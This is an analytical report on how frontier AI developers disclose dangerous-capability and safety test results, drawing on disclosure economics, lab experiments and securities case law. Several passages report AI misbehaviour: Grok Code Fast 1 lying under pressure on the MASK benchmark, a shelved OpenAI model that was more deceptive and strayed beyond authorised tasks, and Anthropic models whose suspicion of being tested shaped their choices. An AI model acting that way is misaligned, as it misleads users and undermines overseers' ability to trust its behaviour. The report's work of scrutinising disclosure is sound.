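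Gemini 3.1 Pro came out one week after the update. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reported a full evaluation "focusing on Deep Think mode". The model had reached none of the critical capability levels, although it had passed an earlier warning level for cyberattacks. The company also disclosed less comfortable results, including that the model succeeded almost every time on three tests of situational awareness that no other model had solved consistently.

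Gallagher suspects that the February update already ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro. If so, people used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google pointed to tests of its predecessor. In the card, Google describes Gemini 3.1 Pro as based on Gemini 3 Pro but doesn't say which of them ran the update. Extra computation could also account for some of the jump in the benchmark score.

The card supports Google's claim that it tested Deep Think, but it dates the results only to February. If the tests were complete by 12 February, the spokesperson had much better evidence than the old evaluation and did not mention it at first. Otherwise, Google released the update before it had finished testing. Fortune (2025) had reported a similar sequence with Gemini 2.5 Pro in April 2025. Google said it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but a week later it had still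 not published a model card.

The xAI dispute leaves less room for interpretation. On 20 August 2025, xAI (2025) published a framework in which its criterion for deploying a model was a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". In the MASK benchmark, a model answers the same question twice, first when asked neutrally and then under pressure to lie. The second answer counts as a lie if it contradicts the first. In one example of the pressured version, the model plays a marketing assistant for a zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths.

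Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI wrote that the results "do not currently pose serious concerns" because the model was for coding and it did not expect wide use as a general assistant. Yet it also acknowledged that people could use the model for general chat, and gave this as its reason for running the tests. The card never mentions the limit, although Gallagher summarises xAI's position as being that the limit did not apply. xAI's framework had no exception for coding models, and xAI (2025) did not add one in the December version, which repeats the limit and which xAI says complies with California's law.

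xAI published both numbers, so it did not conceal the result. It left out the connection between them, and AI Lab Watch (2025), in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, supplied it within weeks by comparing the two documents. The Information (2025), in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, then took up the story. AI Lab Watch also argued that the limit was nearly worthless. A model that lies because its instructions push it to is not necessarily one that pursues goals of its own, and 50% would be far too lenient even if the test measured the right thing. So a precise limit can be a poor measure of danger. It still let outsiders catch a breach almost immediately, which gives other companies a reason not to write one.

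Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own published framework faces a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. In December 2025, just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher complains that this document defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, so the company's detailed promises stayed voluntary and its enforceable ones were vague. Stelling and colleagues had to choose which of the two documents to score, and picked the Responsible Scaling Policy because it was more comprehensive.

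Gallagher includes no reply from Anthropic. The company could reasonably argue that a policy it expects to keep revising is a bad basis for fines, and that it would have written a weaker policy if the law had applied to it. By arguing this, it would concede much of Gallagher's point that companies write looser promises when somebody can enforce them. But the dispute is about what Anthropic promised to do, and it provides no evidence that Anthropic knew more about any model's dangers than it published.

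### From motive to concealment

Developers have a motive to be vague, but honest developers have it too, so the motive doesn't help identify which ones are hiding something. Because declaring a threshold crossed would have had serious negative consequences for Anthropic, it is reasonable to start out more suspicious of the company, but not to grow more suspicious each time it writes "cannot rule out".

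Motivated belief makes the inference harder still, because it can change a conclusion without anyone lying or hiding anything. Suppose a classification depends on four judgement calls: which tests to count, how hard to push the model, how to read the threshold and how to treat an odd result. Each call is equally likely to go either way, and the model stays below the threshold only if all four go in the developer's favour. Neutral staff would reach that result about 6% of the time. If a planned launch biases staff slightly, so that each call goes in the developer's favour 70% of the time, the figure rises to 24%. Each call would still be defensible, and the published sentence would be the same in both cases.

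An outsider could detect this only by giving the same results to people with no stake in the launch and comparing their conclusions. In the United States, a separate body of experts, supervised by a federal regulator, writes the accounting rules that auditors check companies against, rather than the companies themselves. Gallagher wants something similar for AI, which would help even if every developer is sincere.

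Developers have also reached conclusions that went against their own interests. OpenAI declared that GPT-6.2 Astra met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which a company that always chose the convenient answer would not have done. On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

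OpenAI's decision to shelve the model is evidence against the crude version of the critics' case, in which developers always choose to launch. It is weaker evidence about cases involving dangerous capabilities. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, so OpenAI had both commercial and safety reasons to shelve it. By contrast, customers will pay for a model that is good at finding software vulnerabilities. Shelving the model may also have done OpenAI little commercial harm, since it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, about a month after the planned date for the shelved model.

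The public learned of the decision from a newspaper. If a model fails its tests and is never released, its developer may not publish a system card for it. OpenAI can choose to publish findings about an unreleased model, as it did in August with its notice about critical cyber capabilities. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it also wrote that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. But readers who rely on system cards learn only about the models that a developer decided to release. They rarely see the results that led a developer to hold back a model, which would be the most useful for judging how bad a result has to be before the company acts.

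## The case that readers cannot tell silence from ignorance

When a system card contains no result for some danger, readers see the same blank whether the developer found something bad or never looked. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, usually in the case of a company and its investors. In their models, the sender acts in its own interest, the reader knows this, and each anticipates what the other will do. A careful reader can often work out how suspicious to be of silence in general, but not which silences hide something.

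### Why silence should not last

Some economists argue that silence cannot last, because readers assume the worst of anyone who stays silent. *A Model of Voluntary Managerial Disclosure* (Hummel, Morgan and Stocken, 2018) traces this argument, known as unravelling, to papers that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published in 1981.

Suppose every developer has measured its model's safety on a scale from 0 (very dangerous) to 1 (very safe), and the scores are spread evenly. Each developer can publish its score, which readers can verify, or say nothing. Each wants readers to rate its model as highly as possible.

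If only developers with scores above 0.9 publish at first, readers know that the unpublished scores lie between 0 and 0.9, and assume the average, 0.45. Every silent developer above 0.45 then does better by publishing. Once they do, the average of the remaining scores drops to about 0.23, so developers above that publish too. This continues until only those with the very lowest scores have nothing to gain by publishing. Smith makes the same argument in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, with the example of students who can choose whether to reveal their grades.

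If AI developers behaved like this, readers could treat every gap in a system card as an admission of the worst possible result. But the argument assumes that publishing costs nothing and that everyone knows the developer has a score. Economists have two standard explanations for why silence lasts, and each drops one of these assumptions.

### When publishing has a cost

Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model adds a fixed cost, c, to publishing. A developer with score T that publishes ends up with T − c. If everyone below T is silent, readers rate a silent developer at T/2. The developer at the cut-off gets the same either way:

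T − c = T/2, so T = 2c

If publishing reduces a developer's payoff by 0.1, every developer with a score below 0.2 stays silent, and readers rate the silent ones at 0.1. A developer with a score of 0.15 accepts this slightly low rating because publishing would leave it with only 0.05.

This is the natural model for justified withholding. Smith notes a common criticism that the cost of disclosure ought to depend on what the sender has to say. This matters for AI safety because an attacker learns little from a detailed account of how a model failed to plan an attack, but a good deal from an account of how it succeeded. Disclosure therefore does harm mainly when the results are bad, so readers can still infer from a justified silence that the result was probably bad. But they lose the details and can't tell whether the developer was protecting the public or its own launch.

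Smith thinks the cost of disclosure is the more likely explanation for silence when the sender clearly has the information, as when companies black out parts of contracts they must file with the US securities regulator. A developer that says it ran a test but withholds the result also clearly has the information. A different model is needed when a developer does not say whether it ran the test.

### When the developer may know nothing

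Ronald Dye supplied that model in 1985, and Jung and Kwon developed it further in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988). Publishing is free again, but the developer has a result only with probability q, and if it has none, it cannot prove this. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) identifies the same obstacle in several later models, in which unravelling fails when readers are unsure how much evidence the sender has and the sender cannot prove that it has none.

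Let T now stand for the rating that readers give to a silent developer. A developer with a result publishes it if it is better than T and otherwise stays silent. The silent group therefore has two parts:

- developers without a result, who make up 1 − q of all developers and whose models average ½;
- developers hiding a bad result, who make up q × T of all developers and whose models average T/2.

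Readers cannot separate the two, so they rate every silent developer at the average of the whole group:

T = [(1 − q) × ½ + qT × T/2] ÷ [(1 − q) + qT]

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives

qT² = (1 − q)(1 − 2T)

Adding (1 − q)T² to both sides turns the right-hand side into a square:

T² = (1 − q)(1 − T)²

Taking square roots and solving for T gives the cut-off:

T = √(1 − q) ÷ (1 + √(1 − q))

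Substituting this into (1 − q) + qT gives the probability that a developer is silent, √(1 − q). Dividing qT by that probability gives the share of silent developers that are hiding a bad result, 1 − √(1 − q).

| Chance that the developer has a result (q) | Readers' rating of a silent developer (T) | Developers that stay silent | Silences that hide a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
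| 0.75 | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

A developer's silence is more suspicious when the developer is more likely to have looked. But silence itself makes ignorance more likely than it was before, because developers without a result are always silent and developers with one are silent only sometimes. At q = 0.9, a reader starts out 90% sure that the developer has a result and is only 68% sure after seeing that it published nothing. The reader is still that suspicious because they had good reason from the start to think the developer had looked.

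People who disagree about a system card may therefore both be reasoning correctly and differ only in their value of q. Someone who thinks companies rarely have time for proper tests might put q at 0.5 and conclude that most silences are innocent, while a critic who puts it at 0.9 will conclude that most are not.

The value also differs from test to test. A laboratory trial like Active Site's takes so long that a developer is unlikely to have one for a model it finished last month, so silence about such a trial is weak evidence of concealment. But when OpenAI described GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it gave outcomes for only eight of the nine Cyber Range scenarios. Its staff had all nine and ran the other eight, so they probably tried the ninth as well. A technical fault could explain the gap, and one more result would hardly have changed the overall picture, but this kind of omission is worth asking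 about.

More testing can also increase concealment. The share of all developers hiding a bad result (the third column of the table multiplied by the fourth) rises from 21% at q = 0.5 to a peak of 25% at q = 0.75, because more developers have a bad result to hide. It falls to 9% only when nearly everyone has tested.

The exact figures depend on the assumption that scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, but the main result does not. Smith shows that if the scores follow a bell curve instead, the share of developers that publish depends only on q, not on how dangerous models are on average or how widely they vary. In this model, a developer can't justify saying less merely because the possible outcomes have become more extreme.

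Readers underrate honest developers that have no result to report. At q = 0.9, such a developer's model is worth 0.5 on average, but readers rate it at 0.24. The developer would gain a lot by proving that it had not looked, for instance by letting an auditor search its test records. If such proof were easy to provide, unravelling would resume, this time over whether the developer had looked. Readers could then reasonably suspect anyone who refused the audit.

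Jung and Kwon also argue that if investors learn bad news from another source, and managers then publish information showing that things are less bad than investors feared, the managers probably had that information all along. Google's replies about its Deep Think update loosely fit this pattern, since Google mentioned its additional safety evaluations only when asked again. But Google may have run them between the two replies, or its spokesperson may not have known about them at first.

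### Vague statements as partial silence

Developers rarely omit a danger entirely. More often, they effectively give a range by writing something that rules out some possibilities and leaves others open.

If readers are certain that the sender knows the answer, unravelling applies to ranges as well. A sender whose true value was better than the bottom of the range would have said so, and readers should therefore assume the worst value that the wording allows. *Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2021) gives the example of a college that calls itself "top 10" and is probably ranked tenth. By the same reasoning, a model that "does not reach High" is probably just below High.

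This sceptical reading fails if the sender may know nothing. In Hummel and colleagues' model, the sender can give any range that contains the truth. An uninformed sender has to give the widest possible range, since any narrower one might be false. They prove that senders as a group then never reveal everything they know, because those with bad news can give the same range and pass as uninformed. "We cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" is close to the widest range, because it excludes almost nothing. As with silence, a reader cannot tell from it whether the sender is uninformed or hiding bad news.

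Readers can infer more from a narrower statement. In the model, a developer that states any limit must know something, so readers can assume the worst value in the range it gives. But real developers often know only a range. A developer that published the wide range Hong and colleagues estimated for AI's help to novices would be telling readers everything the trial had shown, and they would be wrong to conclude that it knew the upper figure was the true one. Deversi and colleagues accept that senders sometimes use vague language to convey real uncertainty, and that forcing them to be precise would then leave readers overconfident.

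The argument so far depends on readers being able to verify whatever the developer says. But many sentences in a system card are judgements that they cannot verify, such as Anthropic's "very unlikely". In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel found that unverifiable messages become less precise as the interests of sender and reader diverge.

Suppose a developer always wants readers to rate its model's safety 0.1 higher than its true score on the same scale. If readers believed exact scores, a developer with a score of 0.5 would claim 0.6. Readers would learn to discount the claims, developers would exaggerate further, and exact numbers would stop carrying any information. Two broad categories can still carry information, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3", which readers rate at their midpoints of 0.15 and 0.65. A developer at exactly 0.3 would like a rating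 of 0.4, which is 0.25 from each midpoint, so it has no preference between the categories. Developers below 0.3 prefer the lower category and those above it prefer the higher one, so all of them tell the truth.

If the gap in interests shrinks to 0.01, up to seven categories are possible. At 0.25 or more, readers can learn nothing. The reassuring category is also wider. With a gap of 0.1, it covers 70% of the scale, including some models that are not very safe.

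In Crawford and Sobel's model, a developer may know its score to two decimal places and still say only "above 0.3", because nobody would believe a more exact claim. We should therefore expect vague wording on matters of judgement from any developer with a stake in the answer. Vague wording is more suspicious when the developer could easily have let outsiders check the matter.

### When a duty to disclose discourages testing

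In Dye's model, chance determines whether the developer has a result, but a real developer can avoid knowing the result by choosing not to run the test. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1985 that requiring sellers to publish their test results can lead them to test less.

For example, when q = 0.9, readers rate a silent developer at 0.24. If a developer with no result runs a test, it can publish a result above 0.24 and withhold one below. This raises its rating to about 0.53 on average, so it has a strong reason to test. Suppose instead that the law requires every developer to publish whatever it finds, and every developer obeys. Readers then know that a silent developer has not tested, and they rate it at the average, 0.5. Testing would also give it 0.5 on average, minus the cost of the test. If a bad result would also force a delay or expensive safeguards, testing leaves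 the developer clearly worse off.

The duty to publish has made ignorance a believable excuse. Without that duty, readers would not have believed a developer that claimed not to know something it could easily test.

Shavell reached a more favourable view of disclosure duties in 1994, using a model where the cost of investigating varies from seller to seller and buyers cannot see it. Sellers who can hide bad results investigate too much, since part of their gain comes from looking good. A duty to disclose removes that part of the gain, but sellers still have a reason to investigate when the information is useful in itself, because buyers will pay more for something if they know how best to use it.

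Together, these models suggest that a duty to disclose does the most harm when a test's only use is to reassure readers, and when readers forgive a developer for not running it. It does less harm if the developer needs the result for its own purposes. Customers pay for skill at finding software vulnerabilities, so developers would measure that skill whatever the law required. A trial of whether novices can make a virus has much less commercial value, and a duty to publish the result could well discourage developers from running the trial unless the law also required them to run it.

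Developers can also choose tests that suit them. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2018) finds that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose what information to provide, and that a planner could improve the outcome by raising the standard for a pass. A capability threshold similarly turns many scores into a yes-or-no answer, and each developer defines its own threshold.

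However, suspicion can also push a sender to do more research. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (2023) describes a model by Henry in which readers cannot see how much research the sender has done and suspect it of publishing only the flattering part. The sender may do extra research to compensate. Experiments can test whether readers are suspicious enough to have this effect.

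### Are readers sceptical enough?

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested unravelling with a simple game in which one player, the sender, could reveal private information to another, the receiver, or withhold it. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld closely tracked what they expected receivers to do, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback.

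Deversi and colleagues built on this design to study vagueness. They recruited 158 people in Munich and made each a sender or a receiver for 15 rounds, with a new random partner each time. Each round, the sender saw a number from 0 to 5. Receivers earned more for guessing it accurately, while senders earned more when the guess was high. In the precise version, with 78 people, a sender could reveal the exact number or say nothing. In the flexible version, with 80 people, a sender could also give any range that included the number.

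In the precise version, senders almost never revealed a 0 or a 1. They revealed a 2 about 40% of the time and higher numbers more than 80% of the time. After a silence, receivers guessed about 1.65 on average, but the true average was about 1.25.

In the flexible version, senders typically gave a range from their own number up to the maximum, so a sender with a 3 would say "3 to 5". The true number was, on average, 13% of the way up from the bottom of the range, so a receiver who always assumed the lowest number would have been nearly right. Receivers guessed, on average, that it was 25% of the way up.

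The researchers classed 57% of the receivers as sophisticated because they hardly ever guessed the exact midpoint of the possible values. The other 43% guessed it more often, as if every number that fitted the message were equally likely.

Senders gave some information in 75% of rounds when they could report a range, but in only 51.5% when they had to be exact or silent. The less sophisticated receivers still made smaller errors when ranges were banned, by about a quarter of a point. For receivers as a whole, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. It became clear only in an analysis, chosen after seeing the data, that excluded rounds in which senders had not played as theory predicted. The experiment is therefore good evidence that vagueness misleads some readers, but weaker evidence that a ban on vagueness would help readers overall.

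Receivers improved with practice. When a message was vague or missing, their average guess in the flexible version fell from 32% of the way up the range in the first five rounds to 19% in the last five. In the precise version, it fell from 38% to 27%. Receivers were still too trusting at the end, even though they had seen the true number after every round. People who read system cards rarely get such feedback.

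A third experiment gives a reason to doubt that readers simply trust too much. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, asked participants to make a series of decisions, such as spotting fake hotel reviews, either alone or with one of ten AI systems. The researchers varied how many of the systems were poor. Participants with no information about quality used AI too much when poor systems were common and too little when they were rare. Even participants with full information handed only about 58% of the decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. The results show that people cope badly with missing information. But the researchers decided what to disclose, so participants had no seller's motives to consider, and the experiment did not test whether people suspect someone of hiding information.

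The senders in Munich always knew their number. An AI developer might know nothing, so receivers who learned there to assume the worst would judge it too harshly, and more trusting receivers might come closer to the truth. These experiments measure whether people are sceptical enough of a sender who certainly knows the answer, but a reader of a system card first has to judge how likely the developer is to know it.

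### Detection without a penalty

Readers sometimes learn later, from a leak or an outside test, what a developer kept back. Ebert and Schneider (2017), in *Is there more voluntary disclosure if investors are better informed?*, show that whether this threat leads to more openness depends on what readers find out.

Suppose first that readers learn that the developer had a result, but not what it was. They will assume that it was as bad as the average hidden result. This hurts a developer whose result was only slightly below the cut-off for publishing, so more developers publish.

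Now suppose that readers learn the result itself. They rate the developer exactly as they would have done if it had published, so it loses nothing by trying to hide the result. Readers who hear of no leak also become more trusting, because they know that hidden results usually come out. Both changes make silence more attractive. Applying the two cases to the scale used above, with q = 0.9, gives the scores below which developers stay silent:

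| Chance that readers find out | They learn only that a result exists | They learn the result itself |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 90% | 0.08 | 0.42 |

Readers still end up better informed when outsiders are likely to discover a hidden result. With a 90% chance of detection, about 38% of developers try to hide a result, but fewer than 4% succeed, compared with 22% when nobody can find out. Outsiders inform the public, and a developer's own statements become less useful.

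The perverse effect disappears if the developer loses enough by being caught, but the design of the penalty matters. *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2015) considers sellers who must compensate buyers for hiding bad news. In a wide range of settings, larger damages lead to less disclosure, because buyers who expect compensation will pay more for something the seller has said nothing about, which makes silence more profitable. A fine paid to the government instead of the people who were misled would not raise what buyers pay in this way.

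Ebert and Schneider's first case suggests an easy remedy, which is to require developers to register each dangerous-capability test before running it. Readers would then know which results existed without seeing them, and developers with mediocre results would have a reason to publish. The register would also reveal no details to attackers. But it would do nothing about tests that developers chose not to run, and it might give developers another reason to skip tests.

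### Where AI developers differ from the models

The standard models have one audience, but a system card has several. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a developer whose public warning reaches both a competitor and the people who can defend against the danger. The competitor may take the warning as a sign that the developer is ahead, and speed up its own research. Ding's example is Anthropic's April 2026 announcement that Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive called the announcement "fear-based marketing".

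In Ding's model, the most advanced developers stay silent more often because they lose most if a rival speeds up. In a worked example with invented numbers, among developers with evidence of a danger, 18% of the advanced ones warn the public, compared with 28% of the others. If they can also warn defenders in confidence, about 31% of the advanced developers report the danger, publicly or privately. A developer whose system card omits a danger may therefore have told the people who most needed to know, and a reader who has only the card would wrongly count the omission as concealment.

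The models also reduce everything to one score that the developer wants to be high, which does not fit dangerous abilities. Skill at hacking worries regulators, but customers may want it for finding flaws in their own software, so a developer can have a selfish reason to announce it. A system card also covers many dangers. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* discusses what investors should infer about Boston when a firm that sells in Boston and New York tells them only about New York. A reader who finds detailed biology results and nothing on cyberattacks can make a similar comparison, which is impossible when there is only one score. The gap is suspicious if the same staff usually run both kinds of tests.

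Not every sender wants the highest possible rating, either. Smith points out that company managers disclose bad news more often than these models can explain, and suggests that they may want a reputation for candour or fear lawsuits. Hummel and colleagues study managers who want investors' estimates to follow the truth fairly closely. These managers reveal very good and very bad news and keep quiet about results in between. OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity would fit this pattern. If other developers behave the same way, the results most likely to be missing from system cards are the ambiguous ones, from models in what Karnofsky calls the grey zone.

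The line between knowing and not knowing is also least clear when results are ambiguous. Hummel and colleagues treat a manager whose study was inconclusive as uninformed. But someone has to decide that the study was inconclusive, and motivated belief can influence that decision. An auditor who found the test in the developer's records would still have to judge whether the developer had learned anything from it.

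## Does specific wording show what a firm knows? Evidence from company risk factors

A risk factor is a danger that a listed company in the United States must describe to its investors. Companies hedge most risk factors much as developers hedge a system card, saying that something "could" happen and "may" do harm. Researchers can compare these warnings with later events to test whether specific wording shows knowledge and general wording shows ignorance or evasion, as readers of system cards often assume.

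### What the rule asks for

Item 105 of Regulation S-K, a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule, requires a company to discuss the material factors that make its shares "speculative or risky" and explain how each one affects the company. The SEC extended this duty from prospectuses to annual reports in 2005. A company can comply without revealing how likely a danger is or what it might cost.

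According to Jones Day (2020), the older rule already required companies to be concise and discouraged them from listing risks that could apply to any company. Companies still wrote long, generic lists. The SEC's *Modernization of Regulation S-K Items 101, 103, and 105* (2020), which took effect on 9 November 2020, requires companies to put generic risks at the end under a separate heading, and to add a summary of up to two pages if the section is longer than 15 pages. The SEC predicted that its changes "should reduce the disclosure of generic risk factors" (quoted in the National Law Review).

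Warnings about AI have spread quickly since then. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) covered more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 companies. The share mentioning a risk from AI rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024, but many of the warnings were generic or gave no detail on how the company was addressing the risk. Among the largest companies, 20% disclosed three or more AI risks in 2024, according to Deloitte and USC Marshall's *Largest Companies View AI as a Risk Multiplier* (2024). Much of the increase in warnings must reflect wider use of AI. Some is probably copying, since a company looks careless if its rivals all warn of something it leaves out.

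### Why long lists are safe

If a company forecasts sales of $10 billion but sells only $7 billion, its shareholders may sue. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects the forecast if the company published it with "meaningful" warnings about what might go wrong. Huang, Shen and Zang (2018), in *The Unintended Benefit of the Risk Factor Mandate of 2005*, point out that the risk factors companies must disclose may count as such warnings. A careful lawyer therefore adds one more risk factor, because nobody knows in advance which danger will cause a shortfall and another paragraph costs the company almost nothing.

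The Act also protects a forecast without warnings, unless shareholders can prove that whoever made it knew it was false. A company that never looked into a problem is therefore safer than one that did. Economists predict that some disclosure duties also reward companies for avoiding knowledge.

Cazier, McMullin and Treu (2021) found that judges and SEC staff were less likely to find risk factor sections inadequate if the sections were long and standardised. A company may have written such text mainly for a judge, while critics who call it useless are assessing its value to investors.

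A warning that nearly every company includes does little to distinguish companies with a problem from those without one. Suppose 95% of companies that know of a data breach warn that breaches could happen, and 90% of other companies do too. A reader who thought it 50% likely that a company knew of a breach should think it 51% likely after reading the warning.

Companies face different incentives when they first sell shares to the public. The 1995 Act doesn't protect statements in these offerings, although courts apply a similar doctrine of their own. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can also recover losses if the registration statement contained a material falsehood or omitted a material fact that the law required, without having to prove that the company knew. Anthropic (2026) priced its offering of 980 million shares at $83 each on 18 November, or about $81 billion in total, and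 buyers could recover at most what they paid. The maximum fine under California's SB 53 is much smaller, so Anthropic had far more reason to worry about omitting a known event from its prospectus than from a system card.

### What researchers found in the text

The most encouraging evidence comes from the first years of the 2005 mandate. In *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings*, Campbell, Chen and colleagues (2014) counted words associated with different kinds of risk. Companies that faced greater risk disclosed more risk factors, and they gave more space to the kind of risk they actually faced. Investors' assessments of risk and of company value also reflected the disclosures. However, a simple model of how much each company was expected to write explained about 80% of the variation in disclosure, leaving about a fifth that could have been new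 information.

In *Are Risk Factor Disclosures Still Relevant?*, Beatty, Cheng and Zhang (2019) measured how markets reacted when companies wrote more than expected about the risk of being unable to raise money. The reactions weakened after the 2008 financial crisis. The researchers argue that companies became more afraid of lawsuits and began listing risks whether or not they faced them. If that is right, a kind of disclosure can start out informative and lose its value as lawyers learn what is safe to write.

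These two studies mostly concern how much companies write about a risk. Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, looked at how they write about it. Their software picks out names of people, places and organisations, along with dates, times, percentages and sums of money. Specificity is the number of these items divided by the number of words:

specificity = names, dates and figures ÷ total words

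A 200-word risk factor that names two suppliers and a city and gives one date and one sum of money has five specific details, so it scores 2.5%. A paragraph saying that "suppliers may experience delays" scores zero. Markets reacted more strongly to annual reports with specific risk factors, and financial analysts could better assess the companies' underlying risk.

This is good evidence that specific text is more useful to readers, but weaker evidence about what the writers of vague text knew, because Hope and his colleagues could observe only the text and its readers. A company with vague risk factors may have known the details and omitted them to keep them from competitors.

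We have no reason other than hope to expect specific text to be hard to fake, since any company can easily add the name of a city. Details are evidence of knowledge only if a writer without that knowledge could not have supplied them.

Another common measure is how much of this year's text a company copied from last year's. In *Lazy Prices* (2020), Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen compared successive reports by American companies from 1995 to 2014. Companies that changed their wording did worse afterwards. An investor who bet against those companies and bought shares in the ones that had changed little would have earned up to 1.88% a month more than ordinary risk-taking explains. Changes to the risk factors were especially informative. Share prices barely moved when the reports came out, which suggests that few investors had compared the old text with the new.

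Managers apparently knew, or at least suspected, that something had changed, and their wording changed too. But a company may repeat its text because nothing has happened, because nobody has checked, or because it would rather not disclose the news, so unchanged wording does not show that nothing has changed.

### Scoring two sentences about Claude Opus 5.5

Applying these measures to a system card is easy and shows where they fail. In 2026, Anthropic made two statements about Opus 5.5 that are each eight words long as quoted. One is about help with known biological and chemical weapons, and the other is about how much AI has sped up the company's own research.

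| Test | "we treat Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities" | "do not show a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" |
|---|---|---|
| Names and figures among the eight words | 2 (25%) | 1 (12.5%) |
| The same, without the model's name and terms from the safety framework | 0 | 0 |
| Words shared with an earlier Anthropic statement on a similar question | 0 | 0 |
| Could a measurement contradict it? | No | Yes |

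Counting names and figures makes the weapons statement look twice as specific as the research statement, but neither gives a result that Anthropic's staff measured. The two names in the weapons statement are the model's name, which any card contains, and the label of a threshold. The figure in the research statement also comes from the framework's threshold.

The last row gives the useful difference. "We treat" reports a decision, and no experiment can show that Anthropic did not make it. The research statement sets a limit, so an outsider with access to the company's records could find that it was wrong. METR's later estimate of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3, is more informative than either because it gives a measured value and a range.

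The obvious text to check the weapons statement against for repetition is Anthropic's May 2025 announcement about Claude Opus 4, which said that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". Anthropic took much the same position in both, applying the safeguards without saying that the model had the dangerous ability. But the two statements share no words, so a program that measures repetition by word overlap would classify the later one as new.

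The research statement has no words in common with Anthropic's February 2026 remark that ruling out its old threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult". But Anthropic had redefined the threshold between the two statements, so it needed new wording regardless of what its staff had learned. A change in wording is therefore weaker evidence of new knowledge in a system card than in an annual report, where the rules stay fairly stable.

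Repeated text can also be informative. Anthropic's cards for Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 each reported how often suspicion of a test influenced the model's choice, and the figure rose from each card to the next. If the three cards used the same sentence and changed only the number, a repetition score would mark that sentence as boilerplate, even though readers would learn from it that the problem was growing.

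A better test of boilerplate is whether someone outside the company could have written the sentence. Semafor's business journalists tried this in September in *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), drafting their own risk factor about AI ending civilisation, more than six weeks before Anthropic's filing became public. A journalist could also have written "we treat Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities" once Anthropic had announced the decision, but could not have guessed how many participants in the Mythos 5.2 biology exercises said they needed the model.

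### When "may" hides "has"

In the clearest cases of strategic vagueness in risk factors, a company warns that something might happen when it already has. Lawyers call this the hypothetical-risk problem. These cases are unusually helpful for judging what vague wording hides, because lawsuits and leaks sometimes reveal what the staff knew and when.

In March 2018 Google's staff found a bug in the social network Google+ that had exposed the private data of hundreds of thousands of users. Investors who later sued alleged that an internal memo warned that disclosure would bring immediate attention from regulators, and that senior managers chose to keep quiet. Alphabet, Google's owner, had already warned in its annual report that such problems could harm it. In its next two quarterly reports, it wrote that its risk factors had not materially changed. The Wall Street Journal revealed the bug that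 October.

A lower court dismissed the investors' case, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, revived the main claims in 2021. It reasoned that a warning about a purely future danger can mislead investors if the danger has already arrived. Alphabet agreed in 2024 to pay $350 million to settle. Because there was no trial, nobody proved the allegations, and the judges had to assume they were true. If they were, the reports misled investors by repeating the same wording after the facts had changed.

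The Facebook case extended the principle. In its annual report for 2016, Facebook warned that outsiders might misuse its users' data, although it already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had done so. Facebook argued that it was warning about harm to its business, and that this harm was still in the future, since newspapers had reported the misuse in 2015 without any obvious effect on the company. In 2023 a divided Ninth Circuit panel let the investors' claim proceed. The majority thought it misleading to present the misuse itself as hypothetical, even if Facebook did not yet know that its business would suffer.

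Facebook appealed to the Supreme Court, which heard the case in November 2024 and dismissed it 16 days later without deciding the question. The Ninth Circuit's rule therefore stayed in force in California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based. Courts elsewhere have been more lenient. In a 2015 case about the restaurant company Yum! Brands, the Sixth Circuit treated risk factors as warnings about the future, which a reasonable investor would not read as descriptions of the present.

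The lenient view has some merit, because if a company had to attach every past incident to every warning, its risk factors would be even longer and the serious incidents harder to find. But the stricter rule is valuable because it lets readers infer something about the company's past from the word "may".

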